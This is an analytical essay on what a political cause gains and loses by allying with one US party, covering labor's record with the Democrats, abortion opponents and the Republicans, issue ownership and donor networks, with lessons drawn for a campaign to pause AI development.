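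Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Theory of Political Parties* that interest groups and activists make up the party, and that politicians are mostly their agents. (Karol is one of the six authors, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis.) The paper illustrates this with an invented country where teachers and coffee growers help elect a president. Once in office, he neglects their schools and highway, spends most of the budget on fireworks for Independence Day, and wins re-election without their help. The groups then insist on nominees who have already proved their loyalty.

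The story is meant to show why nominations matter more than lobbying. A group can see whether a legislator sponsors its bill, but it can hardly tell how hard she works behind the scenes to pass it, which matters more. Before a nomination, several ambitious people compete for the group's help and none of them is secure, so the group can hold out for someone with a record of supporting its cause.

Bawn and colleagues argue that parties can nominate people for their loyalty to such groups without losing votes, as long as the candidates stay at the edge of voters' "electoral blind spot", a range of positions voters can't tell apart. In a survey of people who voted in 2000, only 54% said that George W. Bush wanted tighter limits on abortion than Al Gore did, or 42% after adjusting for guessing. But the blind spot shrinks when voters learn more. In politically turbulent years such as 1994, legislators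 with extreme records were in much more electoral danger where the local media market matched their district, so that people heard more about them. I expect a halt to a large industry would attract enough attention to fall outside the blind spot.

The two accounts differ on several points that matter to a cause:

- If Karol is right, a party can change within a few years as its incumbents adjust to a group they need. Bawn and colleagues would expect more of the change to come through primaries, as new candidates replace reluctant ones.
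- Karol leaves room for politicians to take up an issue on their own when no organized group cares much about it. Such a position is probably easy to reverse, since nobody is there to enforce it. On the other view, a party has little reason to take up a demand that no organized group is pressing.
- If the party is a bargain among its groups, existing members should be able to keep out a group that threatens them. If politicians manage the coalition, they can admit the newcomer whenever it helps them win.

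The CIO's entry into the Democratic Party suggests that politicians have most of the say over which groups get in, and McCarty and Schickler regard it as a puzzle for the group theory. They also note that the theory poorly predicted presidential nominations, including those of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. But groups can clearly change a party once they are inside. Bawn and colleagues cite research showing that the Democrats who most supported civil rights in Congress in the 1940s came from districts with many union members, not from districts with many Black residents. Unions and liberal activists pressed the party on civil rights for about twenty years before its presidential candidate embraced the cause in 1964.

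### Labor's record with the Democrats

Organized labor is the best case for judging what an alliance with a party is worth, because its alliance has lasted about ninety years and Congress has voted repeatedly on labor's main demands.

Organized labor's greatest legislative success came before its alliance with the Democrats had fully formed. The National Labor Relations Act, or Wagner Act, protected workers' right to form unions, required employers to bargain with them, and created a federal board to enforce both. The Senate passed it by 63 to 12 in May 1935, and the House followed by voice vote in June. Roosevelt endorsed the bill only after the Senate had voted, and signed it on July 5. The CIO was not founded until that November. Union membership then grew from under four million to more than fourteen million in a decade, with help from the wartime economy. The law did much to create the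 organizations that the Democrats later wanted as allies, so it should not be counted among the alliance's benefits.

The alliance became more formal in 1943. That June, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto of a law that restricted wartime strikes and barred unions from contributing to federal candidates. The CIO responded in July by setting up a political action committee under Hillman, which collected voluntary donations, registered voters and worked for Roosevelt's reelection in 1944. Labor could now offer the party all the resources on Schlozman's list.

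Four years later, the party could not protect it from the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The act let states pass "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. It also outlawed many sympathy boycotts and allowed the president to seek court orders suspending major strikes. Truman vetoed the act, but the House overrode him by 331 to 83 and the Senate by 68 to 25. Republicans controlled both chambers but needed Democratic votes to reach two-thirds. House Democrats voted 106 to 71 for the override, as did 20 of the 42 Democratic senators who voted. Most of the Democrats who voted to override came from the South, where unions were weak and the old resistance to the CIO was strong.

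Truman campaigned for repeal in 1948 and his party won back Congress, but repeal failed in 1949. Labor and its allies made four more major attempts to change the law in its favor:

| Years | Main change sought | House | Senate | Democrats in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | End states' power to pass right-to-work laws | Passed, 221–203 | At most 51 votes to end debate; 66 needed | 68 |
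| 1977–78 | Faster union elections and stronger penalties for employers | Passed, 257–163 | At most 58 votes to end debate; 60 needed | 61 |
| 2009 | Recognition of a union once most workers had signed cards | No vote | No vote | 60 at the peak, with two independents |
| 2021 | Stronger penalties, and union fees allowed despite right-to-work laws | Passed, 225–206 | No vote | 50, with two independents |

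These failures had different causes. In 1966 and 1978 a majority of senators voted to end debate, and the bills would probably have become law if a simple majority had been enough. The Senate's Democratic leader kept the 1978 bill on the floor for about five weeks and held six votes on ending debate, so the bill was a legislative priority by the definition used earlier.

In 2009 Democrats briefly had the 60 Senate seats they needed, but several of their senators opposed the bill in its original form, and party leaders gave most of their effort to health insurance. In 2021 three Democratic senators had not cosponsored the bill, so it might have failed even without a filibuster. In the House, though, only one Democrat voted against the unions that year, which shows how far the party had come since 1947. Krimmel, in a doctoral dissertation on alliances between parties and interest groups, points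 out that such alliances have little value when parties are too weak to discipline their members in Congress. That describes labor's position in 1947 well. The party later became more disciplined, largely because conservative southern Democrats disappeared, but by then it no longer had large Senate majorities.

The alliance did win other things. Democratic majorities created a national minimum wage in 1938 and raised it repeatedly. President John F. Kennedy gave federal employees limited bargaining rights by executive order in 1962. In 2021 Democrats passed a rescue of failing union pension plans, estimated to cost about $86 billion, in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. Labor did best where the president could act alone or where the Senate's 60-vote rule did not apply. We can't know how many of these measures Democrats would have adopted without union support, but it is hard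 to imagine the pension rescue without it.

It is harder to show what the alliance prevented. In 1996 President Bill Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it easier for employers to set up their own worker committees, which unions saw as a way to keep unions out. Congress has never passed a national right-to-work law. Democratic opposition is one reason, but the filibuster, which defeated labor's bills, would have made such a law difficult to pass anyway.

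The alliance never delivered a repeal of Taft-Hartley or a major strengthening of the Wagner Act. Unions represented about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s, and about 6% are union members today. Labor law explains only part of this decline, since trade, automation and the decline of manufacturing also contributed. Still, unions had wanted the reforms partly to slow such a decline.

Schlozman told Engler and Engler that even if an anchoring group misses its main goals, the party does not abandon it when public attention moves on. Labor's record supports him, since House Democrats were still passing labor's bill 74 years after Taft-Hartley. Labor's alternative would have been to keep ties to both parties. McCarty and Schickler recall that older studies considered groups with allies in both parties, such as farmers, business and veterans, the most effective at getting policy, while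 labor's members were exposed whenever Republicans governed. But labor may never have had that choice, because business opposed its demands and had great influence among Republicans.

### Capture

An alliance with one party can also leave a group without bargaining power, as Paul Frymer argues about Black voters in *Uneasy Alliances* (1999). A group is captured when it votes overwhelmingly for one party and the other party does not want its votes. Loyalty alone isn't capture, because a group may stay with a party that serves it well. Captured voters stay because they have no alternative, and their party's leaders, knowing this, offer attention and benefits to swing voters instead.

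A captured voter's threat to stay home is also weaker than a swing voter's threat to change sides. A swing voter who switches takes one vote from the party and gives one to its rival, which moves the margin by two, while a captured voter who stays home moves it by only one. Her threat is harder to believe too, because staying home makes the party she likes least more likely to win.

Frymer's evidence runs from the founding of the modern party system to the 1990s. Democrats and Whigs kept slavery off the national agenda before the Civil War because it would have split their coalitions. According to a review of his *Uneasy Alliances*, Black voters were captive to the Republicans from 1865 to the 1930s and to the Democrats after the 1960s. Frymer writes that in 1992, when Clinton ran for president, the Democratic platform did not mention redressing racial injustice, for the first time in almost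 three decades. Clinton also publicly attacked a rap artist, Sister Souljah, for allegedly advocating violence against white people. Twice as many white voters knew about the attack as about his economic plan. White voters approved of it by three to one, while Black voters disapproved by nearly the same margin.

The campaign shows Democratic leaders distancing themselves from a loyal group to win over others. It does not show that Black voters would have been better off if Clinton had campaigned differently and lost. Frymer's mechanism also depends on the other party refusing to compete for the group's votes, and parties sometimes later decide to compete. He compares Black voters with gay and lesbian voters and the Christian right, so he does not think capture happens only to racial minorities.

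Labor fits the idea of capture only in part. In 1993 Clinton pushed the North American Free Trade Agreement through Congress against the unions' opposition. The House approved it by 234 to 200, with 156 of the 258 Democrats who voted opposing it. The main union federation endorsed him again in 1996, which looks like capture. But Republicans have often wanted union members' votes, and the Teamsters, one of the largest unions, endorsed Richard Nixon in 1972 and Ronald Reagan in 1980 and 1984. Individual workers could switch to the Republicans much more easily than unions could find Republican support for stronger labor law. A cause can end up in the same position if its supporters have other reasons to vote for either party but only one party will consider its bill.

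Bawn and colleagues' work suggests a reply to Frymer. A group that can't threaten to leave its party may still threaten to replace the party's politicians. In a primary, the alternative to an unhelpful Democrat is another Democrat, so the group can punish her without helping the Republicans. Because few people vote in primaries, an organized minority matters more there than in November. Even a captured group could therefore have considerable influence, provided it is strong in the places where reluctant politicians face their primaries.

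Labor often could not threaten Democrats in their primaries. The southern Democrats of 1947 had little to fear from unions there. In 2010 unions tried to replace Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas, who had refused to support a bill they wanted the year before. They spent about $10 million on her challenger. Lincoln narrowly won the runoff, then lost the seat to a Republican by more than 20 points. She would probably have lost in November anyway, and the challenge may have frightened other Democrats, but it gained labor no vote in the Senate. Unions have the most influence over nominations in safe districts with many union members, but the representatives of those districts mostly support labor already.

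### Disruption from outside

Frances Fox Piven, a political scientist and sociologist, thinks that poor people's movements should put their effort into disruption rather than party alliances. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), she and Richard Cloward argued that such movements gain most through strikes, sit-ins and other disruption. Politicians win by holding diverse coalitions together, so they may offer reforms when a movement raises an issue that threatens to split their coalition. Piven told Waging Nonviolence that politicians ignore a movement that quietly supports them.

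Schlozman answers that no American movement has kept up effective militancy across society for decades. People tire, radicals and moderates quarrel, and organizations collapse. He accepts that disruption can win concessions at certain moments, and presents alliance with a party as a way for movements to keep influence between those moments.

The timing of the Wagner Act is Piven's best evidence that labor's power did not come mainly from its party alliance. Nearly 1.5 million workers went on strike in 1934, including dockworkers on the West Coast and truck drivers in Minneapolis. Congress passed the law the following year, eight years before the CIO formed its political committee. After labor had settled into the alliance and expelled many of its militants, it never won another law as important for union organizing.

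The strikes of 1945 and 1946 are harder for her to explain. They were even larger, with about 4.6 million workers taking part in 1946 alone. Voters elected a Republican Congress that November, and it passed Taft-Hartley seven months later. Piven and Cloward say that leaders faced with disruption will either make concessions or repress it, so their theory is compatible with both outcomes, but a movement planning a strike needs to know which to expect.

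The composition of Congress is probably a large part of the answer. Democrats had won huge majorities in 1932 and gained more seats in 1934, so the strikers confronted politicians who depended on workers' votes. The majority in 1947 depended much less on those votes. Piven recognizes that protesters need sympathetic voters, and she and Cloward spent years campaigning for the 1993 law that made it easier to register to vote. Labor's experience suggests that disruption can get a reluctant party to act when the party already has the votes to pass a law. An alliance can sustain the demand after the protests end, but labor's alliance could not supply the missing votes in the Senate.

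## Votes gained and lost

Supporters of a cause with a party home have to count both the ballots citizens cast for the party's candidates and the roll-call votes legislators cast on the cause's bill. The two totals can change independently. If one supporter of the bill replaces another in Congress, the party may have won a hard election without adding a vote for the bill. If the party loses seats but its remaining legislators unite behind the bill, the bill may still have more votes than before.

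### What ownership does for a party's candidates

Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1994), in *Riding the Wave and Issue Ownership*, tested whether an advertisement works better for the party that owns its subject, using the 1992 Senate campaign in California. According to Wikisum's *Ansolabehere and Iyengar*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, participants watched a newscast that included stories about crime or unemployment. In the commercial break they saw a campaign advertisement that endorsed either the Republican or the Democratic candidate, with otherwise the same pictures and text. Republicans gained from advertising on crime but not on unemployment, while unemployment was the better subject for Democrats. News coverage of crime similarly helped Republicans, and coverage of unemployment helped Democrats.

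Ansolabehere and Iyengar also tested the rival idea that candidates do best by advertising on whatever is in the news, and found no support for it. The test was weak, because people already knew what was in the news that year and one more broadcast could hardly change that. But if the result holds for AI, many news stories about AI accidents would not by themselves make AI a good subject for a party without a reputation on it.

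Candidates can inherit their party's reputation on an issue. Goggin and Theodoridis (2016), in *Disputed Ownership*, showed Americans short biographies of invented candidates for Congress and varied the party label. The label alone changed which issues people thought the candidate would handle well. A party's reputation on AI would therefore help its candidates equally, whether or not they care about a pause.

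Party loyalty limits how many votes issue ownership can win. *Partisanship now trumps political parties' ownership of issues among voters* (Wright, Clifford and Simas, 2022) reports an experiment on 1,009 American adults in September 2019. Each person read nine headlines, six of them about issues owned by one party, such as terrorism for Republicans or health care for Democrats. They then answered questions about the coming House race and about Donald Trump against four possible Democratic opponents. People who had read about Republican issues were more favorable to Republicans, but the difference was meaningful only among the 161 respondents who leaned toward neither party. Even there, it seemed limited to those who knew the parties' reputations. A few headlines are a much weaker influence than a year of campaigning, and 161 people are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the experiment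 suggests that ownership now wins votes mainly among the small part of the electorate that leans toward neither party.

### Issues that voters agree with but rank low

The best-known evidence that ownership depends on salience comes from Canada. Bélanger and Meguid (2005), in *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice*, which they published as an article in 2008, used surveys from the elections of 1997 and 2000. Respondents said how important each issue was to them personally and which party would be best at handling it. Bélanger and Meguid left each party's own identifiers out when they estimated its vote, so that loyalty would not pass for trust. The environment in 2000 gives one of their clearest results. The table shows the estimated chance that a typical man in Ontario who didn't identify with the Liberals would vote for them anyway:

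| His view of the parties | Environment less important to him | Environment very important to him |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals best at protecting it | 40% | 58% |
| Another party best | 41% | 24% |

Which party a voter thought would best protect the environment made a difference of 33 percentage points if he considered the environment very important, and almost none if he did not.

Bélanger and Meguid tested 55 combinations of a party and an issue across the two elections. Among people who considered the issue very important, ownership significantly raised the party's vote in 33 combinations. Among everyone else, it had a significant effect in 19, but in four of those it lowered the party's vote. Ownership therefore mattered more often among people who considered the issue very important, but not only among them. Bélanger and Meguid's conclusion that competence affects the vote "only" if the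 issue is salient is too strong.

The American evidence is weaker still. In *More Important, but for What Exactly*, Leeper and Robison used eight surveys of presidential elections from 1980 to 2008 to run 48 tests of whether people relied more on an issue when they called it personally important. The expected difference was statistically significant in only eight tests, when chance alone would have produced two or three, and the estimate pointed the other way in twelve. On average, a candidate's position affected the vote about five percentage points more among people who gave the issue above-median importance. An experiment that randomly varied two candidates' positions on five issues also found little support for the effect. Leeper and Robison studied positions, not reputations, so their findings don't directly contradict the Canadian result. But the findings give reason to doubt that American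 voters will act on an issue just because they tell a pollster it matters to them.

People also call many issues important. In the 2000 Canadian survey, 85% said health care was very important to them, 72% said the same of crime and 70% of jobs. Someone who calls five issues very important can't let all of them decide her vote. For the same reason, the AP-NORC answers about keeping AI under human control don't by themselves show that the issue would decide votes.

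A cause whose supporters rank it low may have very few votes to offer a party. Suppose, as an invented example, that 64% of voters share a worry, that 16% of those lean toward neither party, and that one in ten of these ranks the worry above every other issue. They would make up about 1% of all voters. They could decide a close race, but a party can look for 1% in many places, and most of them would hurt it less than a fight with a large industry. Such a cause would probably gain more by making the issue a higher priority for people who already agree than by persuading others to agree. It may also have more influence in primaries than in general elections.

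### The net count of roll calls

When a party adopts a bill, more of its own legislators will usually support it, but some in the other party may stop. Consider an invented Senate in which one party has 53 seats and the other 47. At first, half of the future adopting party and 30% of the other party support the bill. After adoption, support rises to 90% in the first and falls to 5% in the second. The table keeps fractions of senators so that the sums work:

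| Adopting party | Its own votes | The other party's votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 53 seats | 26.5 → 47.7 | 14.1 → 2.4 | 40.6 → 50.1 |
| Has 47 seats | 23.5 → 42.3 | 15.9 → 2.7 | 39.4 → 45.0 |

The bill gains about 21 votes and loses about 12 if the larger party adopts it, leaving it with about 50. That is close to a majority but ten short of the 60 it needs to end debate. If the smaller party adopts it, support rises from about 39 to about 45, but the bill may never get a roll call, since the larger party's leaders decide what reaches the floor.

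The loss depends on how much support the other party had to begin with, so a cause with few supporters there has little to lose. If half of the smaller party had supported the bill too, a fall to 5% would have lost it 21 votes and canceled the whole gain. Letting one party adopt a cause is therefore riskiest when the cause is already popular in both.

Adoption also makes it harder to reach 60 votes in the Senate, where a majority is not enough, as labor found in 1966 and 1978. If 90% of the adopting party's senators and 5% of the other party's support a bill, it reaches 60 only if the adopting party has at least 65 seats, which no party has had since the 1960s. Before adoption, the bill could in principle have picked up the missing votes from either party.

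### How Congress divided over abortion

Opposition to abortion is a good test of this count, because Congress has voted on it for half a century and one party clearly adopted it. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. The 1976 Republican platform acknowledged that the party's members disagreed on the issue, but supported efforts to pass a constitutional amendment to protect the unborn. In 1980, as the Christian right was allying with the party, the platform supported such an amendment outright and promised judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life". Under the definition used here, the party had adopted the cause by 1980 at the latest.

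In *Abortion*, Adams (1997) collected 176 House and Senate roll calls on abortion from 1973 to 1994 and calculated how often each party voted for abortion rights. In the 1970s the parties were only moderately divided. Until 1979, Senate Republicans split in about the same proportion as House Democrats. By 1994, Democrats cast more than 80% of their votes for abortion rights and Republicans cast more than 80% of theirs against, a gap of about 65 points.

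Abortion opponents gained votes among Senate Republicans and lost them among Senate Democrats, as in the invented example. House Republicans, however, had already cast about 80% of their votes against abortion in the 1970s and still did in 1994, so opponents gained almost nothing from them while losing votes among House Democrats. Adams calls the steadiness of House Republicans "a mystery". The Republican Party's adoption of the cause may not have driven the Democrats away, because supporters of abortion rights were organizing in the Democratic Party at the same time and would probably have won over many of its legislators anyway.

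Very few legislators changed their minds about abortion. Adams found that most members voted the same way on it more than 90% of the time over their whole careers, and at most a couple appeared to switch. He thinks the parties changed mainly through turnover, as opponents of abortion became slightly more likely to win seats as Republicans and supporters of abortion rights as Democrats. These small advantages add up over many elections. He cites Brady and Schwartz, who found that antiabortion groups worked in Republican Senate primaries against candidates who supported abortion rights. This evidence fits Bawn and colleagues' account of how parties change better than Karol's.

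Karol's later work on abortion fits both accounts. In *From Personal to Partisan*, Karol and Thurston studied the California State Assembly, one of the first legislatures to deal with abortion in modern times. They argue that legislators' personal backgrounds, such as religion, may matter less to their votes as parties and interest groups draw closer. A party home can therefore make legislators' votes more predictable, for the cause in one party and against it in the other.

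If support for another cause grew mainly through turnover, it would take a long time to rise from 50% to 90% of a party. The division Adams describes took about two decades to develop.

### What the issue did for Republicans at the polls

Voters realigned on abortion after politicians did. Adams used surveys of about 30,000 people that asked whether abortion should be legal in six circumstances. Until the late 1980s, ordinary Republicans were slightly more supportive of abortion rights than ordinary Democrats, so Republicans in Congress cannot have been following their voters. Party identification then changed mostly among people who opposed abortion in most circumstances. In 1972, people who would allow it in fewer than three of the six favored the Democrats by 35 points, and by 1992 they favored the Republicans by 18. Among those who would allow it in all six, the Democrats led by about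 15 points in both years.

In presidential elections, Republicans lost votes among supporters of legal abortion. Respondents who would allow abortion in all six circumstances favored Richard Nixon by 11 points in 1968 and Bill Clinton by 30 in 1992. They made up 35% of the sample, compared with 24% for the strongest opponents. Much else changed between those two elections, so the swing can't be attributed to abortion alone. *Issue Voting in U.S. Senate Elections* (1994) gives more direct evidence. It found that abortion was an important influence on how people voted in some 1990 Senate races.

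The cause seems to have won few converts in those years. Public support for legal abortion in each of the six circumstances hardly changed from 1972 to 1994, although one party argued against it for much of that time. *Abortion Policy Preferences are Structured, Stable, and Consequential* (Hernandez, Lockhart and colleagues, 2025) also describes opinions on abortion as durable. The Republicans gained people who identified with the party and already opposed abortion. Because so few people change their minds about abortion, it may be a poor guide to newer issues such as AI, on which many people don't yet have a firm opinion.

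### Statutes and judges

With the party's support, abortion opponents tried nearly every route that American government offers:

| Year | Aim | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | End federal Medicaid payments for most abortions | Amendment to a spending bill | Passed by a Democratic Congress and renewed every year since |
| 1983 | Declare that the Constitution secures no right to abortion | Constitutional amendment | Failed in the Senate, 49–50, with 67 votes needed |
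| 1984 | Deny aid to foreign groups that promote abortion | Presidential decision | Lifted by every Democratic president since and restored by every Republican who followed one |
| 1995–2003 | Ban one method of late abortion | Statute | Vetoed twice, then signed in 2003 |
| 2018 | Ban most abortions after 20 weeks | Statute | Blocked in the Senate, 51–46, with 60 votes needed |
| 2017–2020 | Appoint three Supreme Court justices | Senate confirmation | Confirmed with 54, 50 and 52 votes |

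The most durable victory in Congress, the limit on Medicaid payments, came before the alliance formed, much as the Wagner Act came before labor's. It passed while Democrats controlled both chambers, attached to a spending bill that Congress needed to pass.

The Republican Party's contribution to banning a method of late abortion was mainly a president who would sign the bill. Vote Smart records that the House passed the ban in October 1997 by 296 to 132, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Clinton vetoed it, and in 1998 the Senate voted 64 to 36 to override him, three votes short. In 2003 the Senate passed a similar bill by nearly the same margin, 64 to 34, with 17 Democrats in favor, and President George W. Bush signed it. The bill also depended on those Democratic votes, but only three Democratic senators later voted to end debate on the 20-week ban.

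The justices needed only a simple majority to be confirmed. Senate Republicans had abolished the 60-vote requirement for Supreme Court nominees in April 2017, after Democrats did the same for lower-court nominees in 2013. Republicans kept the 60-vote rule for bills, giving judges priority over antiabortion statutes. The 20-week ban therefore failed to reach a final vote in January 2018 with 51 senators in favor, while Brett Kavanaugh was confirmed that October with 50.

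Even so, appointments took decades to produce what abortion opponents wanted. In 1989 the Court upheld a Missouri law restricting abortion, and CQ Researcher's *Abortion* (1990) described the ruling as an invitation to the states to challenge the essence of *Roe*. Three years later the Court kept the core of *Roe* by five votes to four. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in that majority. Three of them had joined the Court after the party's 1980 platform promised a different kind of judge, but the party could not yet tell how its appointees would rule.

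Conservative lawyers and activists then paid more attention to Supreme Court nominees' records. In 2005 they helped force President Bush to withdraw Harriet Miers, whose views they did not trust, and he chose Samuel Alito instead. In 2016 Trump published a list of possible justices before the election and promised to appoint opponents of abortion. This resembles the bargain over nominations that Bawn and colleagues describe.

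On June 24, 2022, the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and returned the question to elected officials. The five justices who voted to overrule it were all Republican appointees, three of them Trump's, and the Senate had confirmed each of them with fewer than 60 votes. (Alito could still have met a 60-vote threshold for ending debate, because 72 senators had voted to end debate on him.) In 1973, Republican presidents had appointed five of the seven justices in the *Roe* majority. Justices' votes were much more closely tied to the party of the president who appointed them in 2022 than in 1973, which is strong evidence that the party home mattered.

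The victory came 42 years after the 1980 platform and almost 46 after the first plank. It also took some luck. Trump filled three Supreme Court seats in one term. The Republican Senate had kept one of them open for most of 2016, and another became vacant less than two months before he lost the 2020 election.

Judges could give abortion opponents so much because a court ruling had blocked state bans. Once that ruling was overturned, states could enforce bans they already had or pass new ones. A cause that needs Congress to pass a new prohibition, as an AI pause would, can't get one by changing the courts, though friendly judges might protect the law from legal challenges once it passed.

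The Christian right's other demands also fared badly in Congress. A constitutional amendment to allow organized prayer in public schools won 56 Senate votes in 1984, eleven short of the number needed. An amendment against same-sex marriage got fewer than 50 in both 2004 and 2006. Congress passed a law in 1996 that denied federal recognition to such marriages, with large majorities in both parties, but the Supreme Court struck down its central part in 2013. Two years later the Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage, in an opinion by a Reagan appointee. The movement gained lasting influence in the party, as Schlozman argues, but the party could not supply enough votes to amend the Constitution on these questions.

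### After *Dobbs*

The ruling let voters in many states decide on abortion directly, without having to choose a party. From August 2022 to November 2024, states held 17 votes on abortion, counting Nebraska's two competing measures as one. Most voters supported abortion rights in 15 of them, although in Florida their 57% fell short of the 60% required. In Kansas, a reliably Republican state, 59% rejected an amendment that would have removed the right to abortion from the state constitution.

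Missouri shows that people can vote for a party and against its cause. In the November 2024 election, about 58% of the state's voters chose Trump and about 52% voted to put a right to abortion in the state constitution. Many Trump voters there evidently did not support the abortion ban that Republican-appointed judges had made possible. Republican legislators have nonetheless kept near-total bans in about a dozen states, several of which do not allow citizens to put a constitutional amendment on the ballot.

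The party may also have lost votes because of the victory. In the 2022 midterm elections, Republicans gained only nine House seats and lost one in the Senate, even though inflation was high and the Democratic president was unpopular. *Dobbs* was one likely reason, though weak candidates also hurt them. In 2024 the party dropped from its platform the call for a constitutional amendment to protect the unborn and left the matter to the states. Abortion opponents had by then received the judges they wanted, but many also wanted a national ban, which the party no longer promised.

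## Money gained

In most alliances between a movement and a party, the movement pays the party. Unions have helped finance Democratic campaigns since the 1930s, and they wanted legislation in return. Money should therefore count as a gain from having a party home only if it reaches the cause's own organizations or the candidates who back its demand.

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group that works mainly to elect Democrats, shows how hard it is to tell these flows apart. Maysmith (2020), in *Our historic $115 million investment to defeat Trump*, put election spending by LCV and its affiliates that year at over $115 million. About $70 million of this went to presidential, congressional, state and local races. Another $43 million was supporters' donations to candidates through LCV's fundraising program, GiveGreen. Only $1.3 million went to mobilizing LCV's own members.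 Since LCV exists to elect environmentalists, most of this could count as a gain for the cause. But if a donor would have given the same Democrat $100 anyway, sending it through GiveGreen adds nothing.

### What wealthy donors pay for

The best evidence on donor networks comes from *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar 2018), which studies two groups of very rich people who meet twice a year and commit to giving every year. The industrialists Charles and David Koch started the Koch seminars in 2003 to push Republicans toward free-market policies. The Democracy Alliance has brought together wealthy progressives since 2005. Neither group publishes a list of its members, so the study combines conference programs, leaked documents, tax filings and press reports with records that the Alliance provided.

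An individual partner in the Alliance pays $30,000 a year in dues and pledges at least $200,000 to organizations it has approved. Unions can join too, for $60,000 in dues and a pledge of at least $1 million, so even here organized labor is one of the payers. The Alliance recommends a core list of groups, and partners choose among them:

| Year | Given to recommended groups | Groups and funds | Average |
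|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $32.9 million | 9 | $3.7 million |
| 2006 | $63.8 million | 25 | $2.6 million |
| 2008 | $55.6 million | 32 | $1.7 million |
| 2010 | $50.9 million | 30 | $1.7 million |
| 2012 | $39.1 million | 19 | $2.1 million |
| 2014 | $38.0 million | 21 | $1.8 million |
| 2016 | $71.0 million | 43 | $1.7 million |

From 2012, partners could also meet their pledge by giving to a longer list of approved groups. In 2016 they gave $75 million to 143 of these groups, an average of about half a million dollars each. A place on either list would matter a great deal to a small organization, but the averages overstate how much money the Alliance added. Many partners had supported environmental, women's or civil rights groups before they joined and pressed the Alliance to list their favorites, so some of the money would have reached the same groups anyway.

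The first nine groups included think tanks such as the Center for American Progress, a media watchdog, two organizations that train or recruit political leaders, and a company that collects data on voters. The founders wanted institutions to match those that conservatives had built over decades. Three-quarters of the founders said they did not want close ties to the Democratic Party, though this seems to have meant mainly that they wanted to keep control of the new organization. They had also planned to concentrate on a few effective groups, but the number of groups tripled within a few years. Leaders of progressive organizations came to the conferences to court donors, and more than three dozen of these leaders spoke at the spring 2010 conference.

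The Koch seminars raised more money and spent more of it on the network's own organizations. Members pledge at least $100,000 a year, and many evidently give far more. Two of the network's funding bodies made $936 million in political grants between 2009 and 2015, according to tax records. In the 2012 election cycle, about half of the grant money went to outside groups, including the National Rifle Association and some Christian right organizations. After Republicans lost that year's presidential election, the network reviewed its strategy and began funding mostly its own organizations, above all Americans for Prosperity, which has paid staff in dozens of states. Koch donors expected results in elections and legislation, and the network's managers closed or merged groups that did not deliver them.

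Opponents of abortion could expect little from this network, although the Republican Party had adopted their cause decades earlier. The seminars generally left out abortion, same-sex marriage and religion, because the donors disagreed about them and the Kochs cared more about economic policy. Donors who opposed abortion supported that cause separately. A cause can have a party home and still get almost nothing from the party's richest donor network if the people who run it have other priorities.

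### Foundations, and the money that opponents raise

Health insurance was the Democrats' main legislative project in 2009, yet the Democracy Alliance paid for little of the campaign behind it. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of about 900 organizations, did most of the organizing and had 45 state directors at its height. According to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, member dues and foundation grants funded the coalition, including tens of millions of dollars from Atlantic Philanthropies. The Alliance could hardly have replaced that money, since its partners were spreading about $50 million a year across some 30 groups.

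Foundations have an advantage here because one foundation's leaders can decide to put a large sum behind a single bill. But tax law restricts what many foundations may spend on lobbying and elections, and their grants can end when the bill passes. The coalition wound down most of its work at the end of 2013, while states were still fighting over whether to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. In 2014 the Democracy Alliance hired Gara LaMarche, who had approved the foundation's grants to the coalition, as its president, but it still did not make Medicaid a priority. Its conference programs from spring 2010 to fall 2015 list only eight sessions that mentioned the health law.

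Adoption also raised money for the other side. Wealthy conservatives at the Koch seminar of January 2009 were alarmed by the Democrats' plans for health insurance, and growing numbers of them asked to join. Americans for Prosperity then helped organize about 300 rallies against the bill. It later campaigned against the Medicaid expansion state by state, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues credit it with helping to block the expansion in many of the 19 states that still held out in 2016. By that time the Koch seminars were raising two to three times as much as the Alliance. Obama's presidency frightened these donors for other reasons as well, so health reform can't account for all of it. But a cause that threatens a rich industry should expect party adoption to bring in money against it, and some industries don't wait for that: AI investors were funding super PACs before any party had adopted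 a pause. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.)

### What the party's donors can do for a candidate

A cause may gain more from a party's donor network than the sums suggest. Desmarais, La Raja and Kowal tested this in *The fates of challengers in U.S. house elections* (2015). They used network analysis on the contributions that political action committees and party committees made to House candidates from 1994 to 2010, looking for communities of donors that tended to fund the same people. Incumbents drew on a few well-established communities. Most challengers got money from scattered sources, but some drew on the same communities as their party's incumbents.

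Those challengers won more often. Desmarais and colleagues give the example of a challenger who spends $1.5 million against an incumbent who spends twice as much. Her chance of winning is above 30% with the network's support and below 15% without it. If ten such challengers backed a cause, the network's support would raise the expected number of winners from fewer than 1.5 to more than three, without any increase in their spending.

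The researchers suggest that attentive voters learn from the network's support that a challenger shares the party's agenda and has a real chance of winning. The groups also provide help that does not appear as a contribution. One objection is that experienced donors avoid weak candidates, so their support may predict success more than it causes it. Pacific Standard's *Political Parties Are Networks, and You Want Them on Your Side* says the researchers' article offers further evidence that the support itself helps. Still, donors may know things about a candidate that campaign records don't show, so the true effect could be smaller than a doubling.

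The network's groups also agree to support one another's goals, as the theory of Bawn and colleagues would predict, so a challenger who wins with the help of ten groups has obligations to all of them. A pause campaign that joined such a network would help elect people whose first loyalty might be to unions or abortion rights.

A cause can instead work with one faction of the party's donors. *Political Fractions and Campaign Contributors* (Judd 2020) uses records of contributions above $200 from 1979 to 2012 to sort repeat donors and the candidates they supported into five factions. The most radical free-market Republicans did best when their own donors united behind one candidate and the rest of the party was divided. Once elected, they were less likely than other legislators to get their own significant bills enacted. The progressive Democrats who entered Congress from the mid-2000s were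 much more successful at this, and Judd finds that the two years of Democratic control under Obama do not explain their success. A faction's money can help win a nomination, but whether it leads to legislation depends on what the winners do in office.

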